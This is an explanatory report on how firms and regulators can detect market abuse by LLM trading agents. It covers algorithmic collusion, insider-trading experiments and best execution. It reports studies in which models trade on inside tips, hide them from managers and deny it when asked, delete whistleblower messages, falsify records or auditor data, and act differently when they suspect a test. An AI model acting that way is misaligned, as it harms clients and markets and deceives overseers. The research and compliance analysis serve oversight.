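The best language models only matched a set of fixed rules, and a simple logistic regression detector beat them all. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on 900 labelled examples from the same generator, while the language models were given none. But a surveillance department would also train its detector, and logistic regression needs very little computing power. The language models did even worse on pump-and-dump schemes, where three of the four scored below 46%.

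These scores apply only to a set of records in which half are abusive. Claude Fable's figures imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records, and the logistic regression roughly a tenth. At that rate, the logistic regression would raise about 10,000 false alerts on the 100,000 account-days while finding nine abusive account-days. Real monitoring should produce fewer false alerts, because the benchmark's innocent records can come from the middle of a manipulative sequence and most real trading does not. Even so, none of these monitors could run unassisted on a broker's full order flow.

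Account names also affected the results. When Luo and colleagues replaced names that hinted at an account's role with neutral labels, the models' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the trades were the same. Real account names rarely identify a manipulator, so the lower scores, shown in the table, are more realistic.

In a further test relevant to an analyst's daily work, Luo and colleagues gave the four models 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had submitted, half of which the checking software had rejected, and asked whether each order was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders when given only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when also given the trader's explanation. When instructed to check the rules explicitly, it wrongly approved only 2. The effect was much less clear for the other three models.

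An LLM trading agent can write a fluent justification for any order, and a language model that reviews its trades may accept it. A firm can reduce this risk by having the reviewer make an initial assessment before it sees the agent's explanation. The reviewing models approved no orders that broke the price limit or the ban on same-day resale, but they did approve some that exceeded the account's cash, holdings or borrowing limit. Conventional software can reliably check orders against those amounts, so the language model can be left to read messages and news or draft the analyst's notes.

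### Collusion without an agreement

Every detector so far looks for unusual activity in one account, but collusion between agents may leave none. Members of a cartel compete less so that together they earn more. Human cartels normally need to communicate, and enforcement relies heavily on finding the messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) showed that trading programs can reach a similar result without any messages.

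Their experiments use a market based on a standard economic model by Albert Kyle. Several informed traders know what an asset is really worth and trade on that knowledge, while others trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. The more of an underpriced asset the informed traders buy, the more its price rises for all of them. In a simple version with two informed traders, each orders about 0.71 units for every unit of mispricing when they compete. If they formed a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more.

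The traders in the experiments were Q-learning programs, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Such a program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + ρ × best estimated value next period)

Here α sets how quickly the program forgets old results, and ρ how much it values future profit. Most of the time the program picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tries one at random. Nobody tells it that other programs exist. Dou and colleagues then scored the profits:

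Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and a score of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues report the average score over 1,000 simulation runs for each setting. The average was between 0 and 1 at every level of random trading, and two different mechanisms produced these scores.

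When there was little random trading and many investors ignored new information, prices showed whether someone had traded too aggressively. The programs learned to hold back as long as prices moved moderately, and to trade aggressively after a large move. That response punishes deviation from the shared restraint and makes it unprofitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

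When random trading was heavy, the programs could not use prices in this way, but they still avoided aggressive orders. If an aggressive order makes a large loss by chance, the program gives that action a low value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the order does well by chance, the program repeats it, and further results correct the estimate. Over time the program abandons aggressive orders that were actually profitable. Because every program has the same bias, they all profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

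Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling them collusion, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable, particularly for the second mechanism, in which no program responds to any other. It does not change the finding that other investors lose, but it matters for enforcement because US antitrust law focuses on agreements. Dou and colleagues accept that what they describe falls outside existing antitrust enforcement.

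There are better reasons to doubt that real markets behave this way. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle on a strategy, in a market whose rules never changed. In real markets, traders retrain their systems and new competitors arrive. The programs also all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped them collude but was not essential.

### Tests of collusion with language models

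These results may not carry over to LLM agents, because they do not learn from billions of trades. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested language models in the same type of market in October 2026. They gave each model a plain description of the market, the goal of maximising profit and the results of the last 30 periods. None of the models that traded without further instructions earned more than they would have under competition, and none punished a rival.

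Some LLM trading agents looked like a cartel only because they failed to adjust their orders to the size of the market. Tran and Yu scored agents on how hard they traded, using an index on which 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel. A pair of agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored −5.1 in a market with little random trading and 1.37 in one with a lot. An investigator who examined only the second market would have suspected collusion beyond that of a textbook cartel.

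To test whether trading agents were enforcing a cartel, Tran and Yu copied a running market together with its agents. In the copy, they forced one agent to deviate from its usual behaviour for one period, for example by trading more aggressively. Both versions then continued with the same random events. If the rival reacted in the copy and its reaction made the deviation unprofitable, the agents were enforcing a cartel. If the rival carried on as before, they were not, even if profits were high.

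The distinction mattered in a second experiment, in which agents set the price of a product. Tran and Yu trained some small models against a rival that copied their last price, and others against one that often undercut them. Agents of both types earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when they later faced a copy of themselves. Only agents trained against the undercutting rival punished a price cut effectively, and they did so in four of nine training runs. An observer could not distinguish the two types by prices and profits alone. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about power trading, where high profits can have causes unrelated to coordination.

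Among the larger models that Tran and Yu tested without training, only GPT-5.2 responded to price cuts by cutting its own prices, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. They did not test agents with tools or the latest models from most providers. Their results give reason to doubt that language models collude by default, but do not show what a more capable agent with a long memory would do.

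The number and variety of agents also affect how much they collude. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents raised prices by 22% above the competitive level and three raised them by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%. Giving two agents different information cut the increase from 22% to 7%. A heavily traded share has far more than five traders, so this kind of collusion seems more likely in thinly traded securities or among a few specialised market makers.

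Using a variety of models may be a weaker protection against collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) had five buyers and five sellers trade for 30 rounds, and found that sellers running different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers running the same one. Variety still helps against herding, because agents that share a model may share its errors, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out.

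### Why surveillance of single accounts misses it

The systems described above would have little reason to flag a colluding agent. It orders 0.53 units where a competing agent would order 0.71, but it does not cancel unusually large orders, trade against its own orders or send messages to its rivals. Spoofing rules have no condition for orders that are too small, and a broker would see the smaller orders as welcome caution.

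Pooling the accounts helps only in part. A venue or regulator could see that several agents all traded less aggressively than expected, but it would need to know what information each agent had about the asset to work out how they would have traded if they were competing. The agents might also have traded this way because they had the same cautious instructions. Tran and Yu's test would give a better answer, but an investigator cannot force a firm to cheat on the suspected collusion in a live market. The firm would instead have to supply a working copy of the agent, with its model version, instructions and memory, to run in a simulated market. Few supervisors have the staff to run such a test today.

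Schemes that involve messages are hard to detect from orders alone, because each purchase by a persuaded follower is an ordinary order. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents launched an asset, promoted it to others and then sold it. A control that checked transactions intervened most strongly against suspected pump-and-dump trades, but it left most of the flagged events unblocked and could not act on the promotional messages. To detect such a scheme, an investigator has to connect the first holder's purchases, the messages and the later sale, which may be in three different companies' records.

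### Orders that never reached the surveillance system

Even a good detector can't flag orders it never receives. In March 2024 two US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, fined JPMorgan about $348 million for failings in its trade surveillance. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. In May 2024 the CFTC ordered the bank's securities arm to pay $200 million over billions of unmonitored orders. The bank had discovered the problem itself, and said its review of the missing data found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market.

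None of this involved AI, but it is a useful warning for brokers that accept orders from agents. JPMorgan said the largest gap, on one venue, consisted mainly of orders from clients who traded through the bank's market access. An agent that trades through its deployer's broker is in much the same position. Each new connection for agents also adds a source of data that somebody has to link to the surveillance system. A broker can find such gaps by regularly comparing the number of orders in its surveillance system with the number in each venue's records.

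A firm that monitors all its own trading, as Article 13 of RTS 6 requires, can still miss manipulation across products. A trader might enter false orders in a future to move the price of the related shares, and a rule that compares orders within a single book would not connect the two. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reported in June that trading desks were under pressure to improve cross-market surveillance, and that AI could help them follow abuse across instruments and venues.

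Regulators can combine data from several firms, but the Consolidated Audit Trail covers only US shares and options, not futures. The EU has no single database of orders. Its Listing Act of 2024 amended MAR to require national authorities that supervise venues with significant cross-border trading to set up a mechanism for exchanging order data. This would help with a scheme spread across Paris and Frankfurt, but not with one that extends to a crypto exchange outside the EU.

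### The tools that regulators are building

Regulators have also begun to use AI, partly because they struggle to recruit enough staff, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). CFTC chairman Michael Selig has said that the US agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 4 December 2026) reports that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

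The FCA has described a more limited role for AI agents. In a draft speech for 22 October 2026, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said they could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would keep the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*. The FCA was still considering the idea then.

That division of work fits the evidence from *ReguSim*, in which language models were mediocre at detecting manipulation but improved when told exactly what to check. The base-rate problem is even worse for regulators than for brokers because regulators watch whole markets. A tool that flags 1% of innocent trading would produce more alerts than a small enforcement team could review, but one that gathers the orders, messages and news for a case already under suspicion could save the team weeks. The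 agencies have published little about how accurate their tools are, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the tools would detect manipulation by an LLM agent.

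## Detecting insider trading by an agent

An insider's trade can look ordinary, so investigators usually start from the news and work backwards. After a takeover bid or profit warning moves a price, they look for accounts that traded profitably just before the announcement, then for how the owners could have known. An LLM trading agent makes both steps harder, because a suspicious trade may not stand out from its other trades and it has no personal contacts at the company for investigators to trace. But the software around it may have logged the exact document it opened before it traded.

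### Looking back from the announcement

Suppose a share closes at €20 and a bidder offers €26 the next morning. Analysts at the venue or the regulator collect the purchases from the previous two or three weeks and calculate how much each account gained. The largest gains usually belong to diversified funds, so the analysts rank accounts by how far each purchase differs from the account's usual trading.

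| Account | Purchase before the bid | Usual purchase | Gain at €26 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 40,000 shares | About 38,000 shares every month | €240,000 | Low |
| Private customer | 5,000 shares (€100,000), two days before | About €4,000, in large companies | €30,000 | High |
| Agent account | 100 shares (€2,000), four days before | About €2,000, in dozens of small companies | €600 | Low |

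Analysts would investigate the private customer first, although the index fund earned eight times as much. They would check whether the customer sold other holdings to pay for the shares, or bought options, which can multiply the gain. The SEC also looks for groups of traders who repeatedly bought ahead of news about different companies, since a shared source could explain the pattern.

The ranking works because most investors rarely buy just before a bid by chance. If 2% of companies receive a bid in a year of 250 trading days, a random purchase has a 0.08% chance of falling in the ten trading days before one. An investor who makes ten purchases a year would do this by chance about once in 125 years. An agent that makes 300 would do it about once every four years, and a broker with 1,000 such agents would see about 240 cases a year.

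Repeated success is better evidence. If the coincidences were independent, only about two of the 1,000 agents would have three or more in a year. But agents that run the same model and read the same news will often buy the same shares, so their lucky trades will cluster.

The analysts can also miss a trade in the shares of a company other than the one the inside information is about. In April 2024 a US jury found a former employee of the drug company Medivation liable for buying options in a competitor, Incyte, after he learned that Medivation was about to be sold. A language model can list a company's competitors in seconds, so an agent that reads a tip could easily identify the same kind of trade.

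### Linking the trade to a source

A well-timed trade only raises suspicion, and investigators still have to connect the trader to someone who had the inside information. Article 18 of MAR requires companies, and advisers such as banks and law firms, to keep insider lists. Each list names everyone working for the firm who has access to the information, and records why and when each person gained it. The United States has no general duty to keep such lists, so investigators there ask the company and its advisers for a chronology of the deal and the names of those involved. They then compare the names with the suspicious accounts, looking for family ties, past work together and phone calls.

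A call record shows that two people spoke but not what they said, so investigators rely on the surrounding facts, such as a first-ever options trade minutes after the call. The evidence linking a conversation to a trade changes when the trader is an agent.

| Link | Human trader | LLM trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A name on an insider list | The access rights of the agent's account, since the list names only people |
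| Contact | Calls, messages and meetings | Emails read, documents retrieved, messages from other agents |
| Motive | Debts, or a payment for the tip | An instruction to earn a return, which was there all along |
| Change of habit | Unusual size or timing | Possibly none |
| Explanation | An interview | Text that the model generates afterwards |

If the tip was in an email or a document store, the access log may be better evidence than a call record. It could show that the agent opened a draft offer at 10:02 and bought the shares at 10:04. The insider list may be less useful, because if a bank's search assistant can return a page from that draft, everyone who can query the assistant has access to the inside information, whether or not they are on the list.

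Inside information is harder to trace when it passes through an agent's memory. Suppose the agent reads the draft on 3 March and saves a note that the company "looks undervalued", without naming the source. On 20 March it buys after reading only the note. An investigator who sees only the 20 March session will find an opinion that looks innocent. To preserve the link, the software would have to attach to each note a list of the documents in the agent's context when it wrote the note. The same problem arises when one agent recommends a purchase to another without giving the reason.

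A person can also use an agent to disguise insider trading. An executive who knows of a bid for a chemicals company might ask the agent to research mid-sized chemicals companies and buy shares in the best one. The agent's records would show only public research, but investigators could still examine the executive's calls, messages and place on the insider list, so a traditional investigation would work better than studying the agent.

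### The Apollo Research experiment of 2023

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model would trade on an insider tip without being told to. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the set-up. GPT-4 played an automated portfolio manager that could look up market data, send messages and trade in a simulated market. One email in its prompt revealed a coming merger and another said that the firm was struggling. The prompt also contained earlier steps with pre-written reasoning, including the thought that an insider trade "could also risk the firm if we are caught". The model had to explain each trade to its manager, Amy.

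| Version of the prompt | Runs in which GPT-4 traded on the tip | Trades in which it hid the tip from Amy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 75% | About 78% |
| Without the email about poor performance | 10% | 61% |
| With all pressure removed | 0% | No trades |
| With discouragement of illegal trading | About 8% | About 95% |

When the model had given a misleading report and the researchers asked whether it had known of the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. About half of all standard runs included an insider trade, a misleading report and a denial.

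Discouraging insider trading in the prompt sharply reduced it, but the model hid the tip in its reports on nearly all the insider trades that remained, although there were few of them. If that rate of concealment holds more generally, a firm that forbids insider trading in the prompt will have fewer cases but will find almost none of them by reading the agent's reports.

Apollo showed a version of the scenario at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. Hogg (2023) reported in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that the model at first declined to trade because of the risk. It made the trade after further messages said that the firm might not survive and that everyone was counting on the model.

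Staff at the Bank of Italy tried to replicate the insider trade and at first failed. They later built a related test, described in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa, Coletta and colleagues, 2024). Models played the chief executive of a financial company and could take customers' assets to repay the company's debts. GPT-4o did so every time in the basic version, although when asked directly it could correctly explain that a custodian must not misuse customers' funds.

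### Newer models in the same scenario

Later reconstructions have produced very different rates of insider trading. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) combined wording from Apollo's prompts into 149 new prompts and ran them on a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model traded in a minority of cases, and most of its responses counted as refusals, a category that included everything except making or finding the trade.

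Onyame, Zhou and colleagues ran the largest reconstruction in October 2026 and reported it in *When Agents Collude*. They tested seven open-weight models with four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination. Each model worked either alone or as a team of three agents, in which one gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the last decided on the trade and reported to the manager. The table gives percentages of all runs. "Kept hiding it" means that the agent traded on the tip, concealed it in the report and maintained the deception when questioned.

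| Model | Traded, alone | Traded, team | Kept hiding it, alone | Kept hiding it, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 72.2 | 20.7 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.0 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 78.6 | 23.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3 | 56.0 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.7 | 70.3 | 58.5 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 25.9 | 57.1 | 22.9 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 14.7 | 56.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 |
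| All models | 35.4 | 68.2 | 31.0 | 62.2 |

Every model traded on the tip more often as a team than as a single agent. The gap was widest when the prompt threatened the firm with closure and the agent with deletion. Under that threat, with instructions to act lawfully and refuse inside information, single agents traded in 10% of runs and teams in 91%. Single agents traded in 45.4% of runs when told that detection was unlikely and in 22.1% when warned that regulators were watching closely. The warning made little difference for teams (67.5% against 61.5%).

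Part of the team effect may come from how Onyame and colleagues divided the work. The first agent's role was to pass on relevant public and private signals, which could have made the tip look like legitimate research by the time it reached the agent that made the decision. Real firms might well divide the work the same way, so a firm that plans to deploy a team of agents should test the whole team.

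Further training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, reduced the share of runs in which teams kept up the deception from 62% to 30%. A second stage, in which a smaller honest model guided the larger one, reduced it to 15%.

None of the seven is a current leading model, and the evidence on leading models is less direct. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3, but would still submit falsified measurements to auditors to avoid a regulatory violation. In the trading test by Luo and colleagues, which involved no inside information, the checking software rejected 28.8% of Kimi K3's orders under an aggressive persona and 9.0% under a conservative one, compared with 13.7% and 9.2% for Claude Fable. All three models with usable results also broke the rules more often when told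 to maximise profit. The groups traded on different price paths, however, which may explain some of the difference.

Financial pressure may matter less outside such prompts. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents with falling revenue in a long business simulation were not detectably more likely to send misleading messages. Their estimated odds of doing so were 0.85 times those of other agents, but the 95% interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so pressure could still have doubled the odds.

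### Why asking the agent is weak evidence

In experiments by Onyame and colleagues, teams that traded on the tip hid it and stuck to their story about nine times in ten. Even an honest-sounding answer may not describe what happened. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named options across the whole range, because they had not made a choice until they were asked. A model asked about an old trade can likewise produce a reason that did not exist before the question.

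Shkolnikov also put both models in Apollo's scenario and asked whether non-public information had reached them before the announcement. Gemma 4 26B leaned towards a false "no" 33 percentage points more when the manager did not already know the source, and Qwen 3.6 27B 13 points more. The effect depended heavily on wording, at 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. An investigator might get a more truthful answer by first showing the agent that the source is known, but the answer would then add little to the investigation.

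A probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a running model instead of its text, may reveal more. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Apollo researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on concealed insider trading, where logistic regression worked best. In *The Secret Agenda*, internal patterns separated runs in which the model traded from those in which it refused, but features labelled as deception mostly failed to activate when models lied in a different game. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, which rules out most brokers and regulators when the model is commercial.

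The logs are better evidence, provided that the agent cannot alter them. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models that monitored staff messages at a fictional crypto-trading firm. The firm's chief executive asked them to delete a whistleblower's messages about fraud, and twelve complied at least once in ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. In a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a file of company assets. The model removed the line recording a $35,000 payment to the founder, although it later refused to falsify board minutes.

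### What role-played scenarios can and cannot show

These experiments show that a model can trade on a tip without any instruction to do so, and which conditions make this more likely. They do not measure how often deployed agents do it, because researchers choose the tip, the pressure and the available actions to provoke a failure. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for interesting failures, and that 20 runs per model are too few to rank models.

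Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplies the character and the objective, so a lie told in that role does not show that the model formed a deceptive aim of its own. Gemma's preference for concealment rose by about 48 points and Qwen's by about 24 when the prompt spelled out the tactic of hiding the source as well as a motive for doing so. This is a good argument against treating the scenario as proof that a model is scheming, but it reassures a compliance department less, because deployed agents also get their roles from prompts. A desk head who writes in a prompt that the fund will close unless returns improve has recreated much of Apollo's scenario.

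Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In 12 of 20 runs of a sabotage scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be under evaluation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo gave such awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's insider-trading scenario is especially easy to recognise because descriptions of it have been public since 2023 and newer models may have been trained on them.

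The tip in Apollo's scenario is also unmistakable. A real agent is more likely to find inside information in a calendar entry or an unlabelled attachment, and a model that refuses every obvious tip might trade on that information without treating it as secret. A firm could test for this by planting an invented merger in a copy of the agent's usual documents, clearly marked as confidential in some runs and unmarked in others. If the agent buys the affected share more often than in runs without the merger, the firm has evidence that its own system trades on such information, which Apollo's scenario cannot provide.

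### Keeping inside information away from agents

Prevention is more promising than detection, because an agent cannot trade on information it never receives. US law already requires brokers to maintain policies against the misuse of inside information, and banks do so partly through information barriers, which separate staff who work on deals from staff who trade. An agent's access rights serve as its barrier, so a trading agent should have its own account with access only to material cleared for the trading side. If it inherits the rights of whoever starts it, an agent started by a senior executive could read files from both sides.

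Two agents on opposite sides of an information barrier can safely use the same model, because an ordinary request does not change the model's weights, but they cannot safely share a memory or a search index. Fine-tuning a model on deal documents and then giving it to traders would also breach the barrier, and no access log would record the leak.

Access rights do not stop an outsider from emailing confidential information to an agent. A firm can screen incoming text for confidentiality markings, code names of current deals and senders at companies that are in talks. The screening software needs a list of these deals and companies, so it belongs on the deal side of the firm's information barrier. Its block notices must also omit the reason, because a notice that mentioned a merger would pass on the tip.

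If a tip gets through to an agent, the firm can make the agent forget it, which is impossible with a person. The firm can keep a copy for investigators and restore the agent from a snapshot taken before it read the email. The firm must also delete any notes the agent wrote, and any messages it sent to other agents, after that snapshot.

A restricted list names the securities that a firm's staff may not trade, often because the firm is advising on a deal. For an agent, the order system should enforce the list with a hard block. An instruction in the prompt is weaker. Nandi and colleagues found that a reminder reduced self-matches, while a pre-trade control eliminated them. The block must cover options and other instruments linked to the share, and perhaps the securities of close competitors, given the Medivation case.

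Blocking an order can leak information. If an agent tries to trade the shares of 200 companies and the system rejects three as restricted, the agent can infer that something may be happening at those three companies. Banks have a similar problem with staff, so they keep a second, secret watch list. Staff may still trade the securities on it, but compliance monitors the trading. For agents, the firm could return the same message for every blocked order, without giving the reason, and alert a person when an agent receives several rejections.

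Private customers have none of this protection. If an agent has access to both a customer's work email and brokerage account, no barrier stops it from trading on confidential information in the email. The simplest precaution is to keep the work email disconnected. A broker could also ask where the customer works and block the agent from trading the employer's shares, but that would not help if the customer is a lawyer or consultant with confidential information about other companies.

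### When an agent works out the secret

An agent may also predict a takeover without receiving a tip. For example, it might notice that a company has postponed its investor day and that its corporate jet has flown twice to a competitor's home town, conclude that a bid is likely, and buy. If all the information it used was public, this is research, however accurate the prediction. Under MAR's recitals, research and estimates based on public data are not in themselves inside information, and US practice accepts the "mosaic" method, in which an analyst combines public facts with minor non-public ones.

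The case is doubtful when one fragment is private. For example, the agent might also have read its deployer's calendar, which showed a call with a mergers lawyer. The firm could rerun the decision with and without that entry, as it would to test the influence of a news article. If the agent buys far more often with the entry, the entry probably decided the trade, even if a human analyst would have thought it trivial. Whether the entry counts as inside information is a legal question.

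A ranking of well-timed trades does not distinguish an agent that worked out a secret from public information from one that received a tip. An honest deployer's best defence is a saved record of the agent's searches and documents, with timestamps showing that the information was public before the order. The model's own account is a poor substitute, because agents in experiments by Onyame and colleagues also attributed their insider trades to market trends and public analysis. Rerunning the agent with a document removed from its context has a limit too, because if the provider trained the model on confidential conversations, the secret may still be in the weights.

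### Prediction markets

Inside information on a prediction market may be a military order or the content of an unreleased video. The people who know it often work for organisations that have never had to keep an insider list. Investigators can still rank the accounts that bet on an event after it happens. Outsiders can do the same on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, because it records trades on a public blockchain, although they see wallet addresses instead of names.

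Several cases of suspected insider trading on prediction markets became public in early 2026. A Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before US forces captured him in January. US prosecutors later charged a soldier with using classified information to place the bets. In February Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets on military operations. The same month Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated US exchange, announced that it had fined and suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube creator MrBeast and had traded on contracts about the channel. All the suspects were people, and none of the cases depended on an LLM agent's choice of bet.

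Agents would make the ranking less reliable. A contract that costs 8 cents and pays $1 should win about 8% of the time if the price is fair. One account has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning three unrelated bets of this kind in a row. But if 10,000 agents each place three such bets, about five will win all three by luck.

An agent that controls its own wallet can split a bet among many addresses so that none of them attracts attention. Investigators can group the addresses if the money came from a common source, and can learn the owner's name if that source was an exchange that checks its customers' identities. They would then have to find out what the agent had read, and there may be no broker to ask.

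Restricted lists work poorly here because new contracts appear every day and may concern almost anything. For a video editor's agent with access to unreleased videos, the list would have to include every contract about the channel, even those that do not name it. It is safer to let the agent trade only in approved categories unrelated to the deployer's work, such as the weather.

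## Checking best execution when an agent decides

An LLM trading agent can avoid market abuse and still cost a client money by trading late, choosing a poor venue or trading too often. Best execution, a broker's duty to seek the best result reasonably available for a client's order, covers some of these failures. Firms check it by comparing the prices their clients got with a benchmark price. The result depends heavily on when the comparison starts, because an agent may read and reason for minutes before it sends an order.

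### What the duty requires in late 2026

Article 27 of MiFID II, *Obligation to execute orders on terms most favourable to the client*, requires investment firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result. They must consider price, costs, speed, the likelihood of execution and settlement, and the order's size and nature. In the UK, the FCA's *COBS 11.2A Best execution* uses the same wording. For a retail client, firms must judge the result by the price plus all costs of execution. A UK firm must also be able to show the client or the FCA, on request, that it complied.

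In the United States, FINRA's Rule 5310, *Best Execution and Interpositioning*, requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security. A broker that does not check every order must, at least quarterly, review its results for each security and type of order and compare them with what competing markets offered. Neither standard guarantees the best price on every order, so checking mostly means looking for patterns.

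The EU is replacing public reports on execution quality with stricter internal monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2026) repeals the detailed rules for these reports by venues and firms. It also requires firms to decide in advance how far clients' prices may deviate from reference prices, and how many orders must meet those prices. The regulation, now numbered 2026/825, entered into force on 12 August 2026 but applies only from 12 February 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on firms order execution policies under MiFID II* (2026).

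Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the SEC extended monthly reporting on execution quality, under Rule 605, to US brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts. The SEC later moved the compliance date from December 2025 to 1 August 2026, as Reg Compliance Watch's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information* notes. Quarterly reports under Rule 606 show where brokers send their customers' orders. The SEC also proposed its own best-execution rule in December 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025. It would need to issue a new proposal to try again, according to its *Regulation Best Execution* (2025).

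### What a purchase of 10,000 shares costs

A fund manager's agent decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is €50.00, and the broker fills the order in several pieces at an average of €50.06. The usual measure of the cost is the implementation shortfall:

cost = shares bought × (average price paid − benchmark price)

If the benchmark is the price at the time of the decision, the cost is 10,000 × €0.06 = €600. That is 0.12% of a €500,000 purchase, or 12 basis points (hundredths of a percent), before fees. A €250 commission would add 5 basis points.

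This formula leaves out shares that the agent decided to buy but didn't. With a price limit of €50.02, the agent might have bought only 4,000 shares, for €80, or 4 basis points, more than at the time of the decision. If the price then rose to €50.50, buying the other 6,000 would cost an extra €3,000. A report on completed trades alone would omit that €3,000 and make the limit look like a good idea.

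### When the clock starts

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 LLM trading systems and found that the model's thinking time delayed all of them. TradingAgents, the most widely used, took more than four minutes per decision. In the example, the agent reads a price of €50.00 at 10:00 and sends its order at 10:04, when the price is €50.05. The table applies four benchmarks to the same purchase. The volume-weighted average is the average price of all trades in a period, with larger trades counting for more.

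| Benchmark | Benchmark price | Cost | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when the agent began | €50.00 | €600 | 12 |
| Price when the broker received the order | €50.05 | €100 | 2 |
| Volume-weighted average while the order filled | €50.07 | −€100 | −2 |
| Volume-weighted average for the whole day | €49.96 | €1,000 | 20 |

The FCA's *Best execution in UK listed cash equities* (2025), a review of eight wholesale banks, describes implementation shortfall as running from when the broker receives the order. That is a fair test of the broker, who could not have acted earlier, but it leaves out €500 of the €600. To measure the rest, the deployer has to record the price both when the agent starts work and when it sends the order. If the agent's log dates the decision to the final tool call, the measured shortfall will omit the cost of the four minutes of deliberation.

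If the broker's own agent had spent those four minutes on the order, the broker would have received it at 10:00, and the same measure would show 12 basis points. FINRA's measure of price improvement starts later, when the market receives the order. It would show 2 basis points whichever firm's agent caused the delay, so a US broker would have to find the problem in its separate review of execution speed.

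A single costly delay proves little. A share with annual volatility of 25% typically moves by about 14 basis points in four minutes and about 4 basis points in 20 seconds. Some of those moves help the client, and random ones would average out over many orders. For four-minute delays, distinguishing an average cost of 3 basis points from chance would take roughly 85 independent orders. If the cost persists over that many orders, the agent may be reacting to news that faster traders have already acted on.

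A slow agent may still be worth using. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that slower, multi-step reasoning leads to better decisions, but that speed can matter more when opportunities are brief. Best-execution checks measure the cost of the delay but not any gain from the better decision.

A deployer can't rely on published returns to check best execution either. Many studies assume that an agent's orders fill completely at the closing price it has just seen, according to *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026). In simulations in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), tighter limits on speed cut the proportion of orders filled from 87.6% to 72.2% and the return from 42.3% to 33.0%. Those figures average only three runs.

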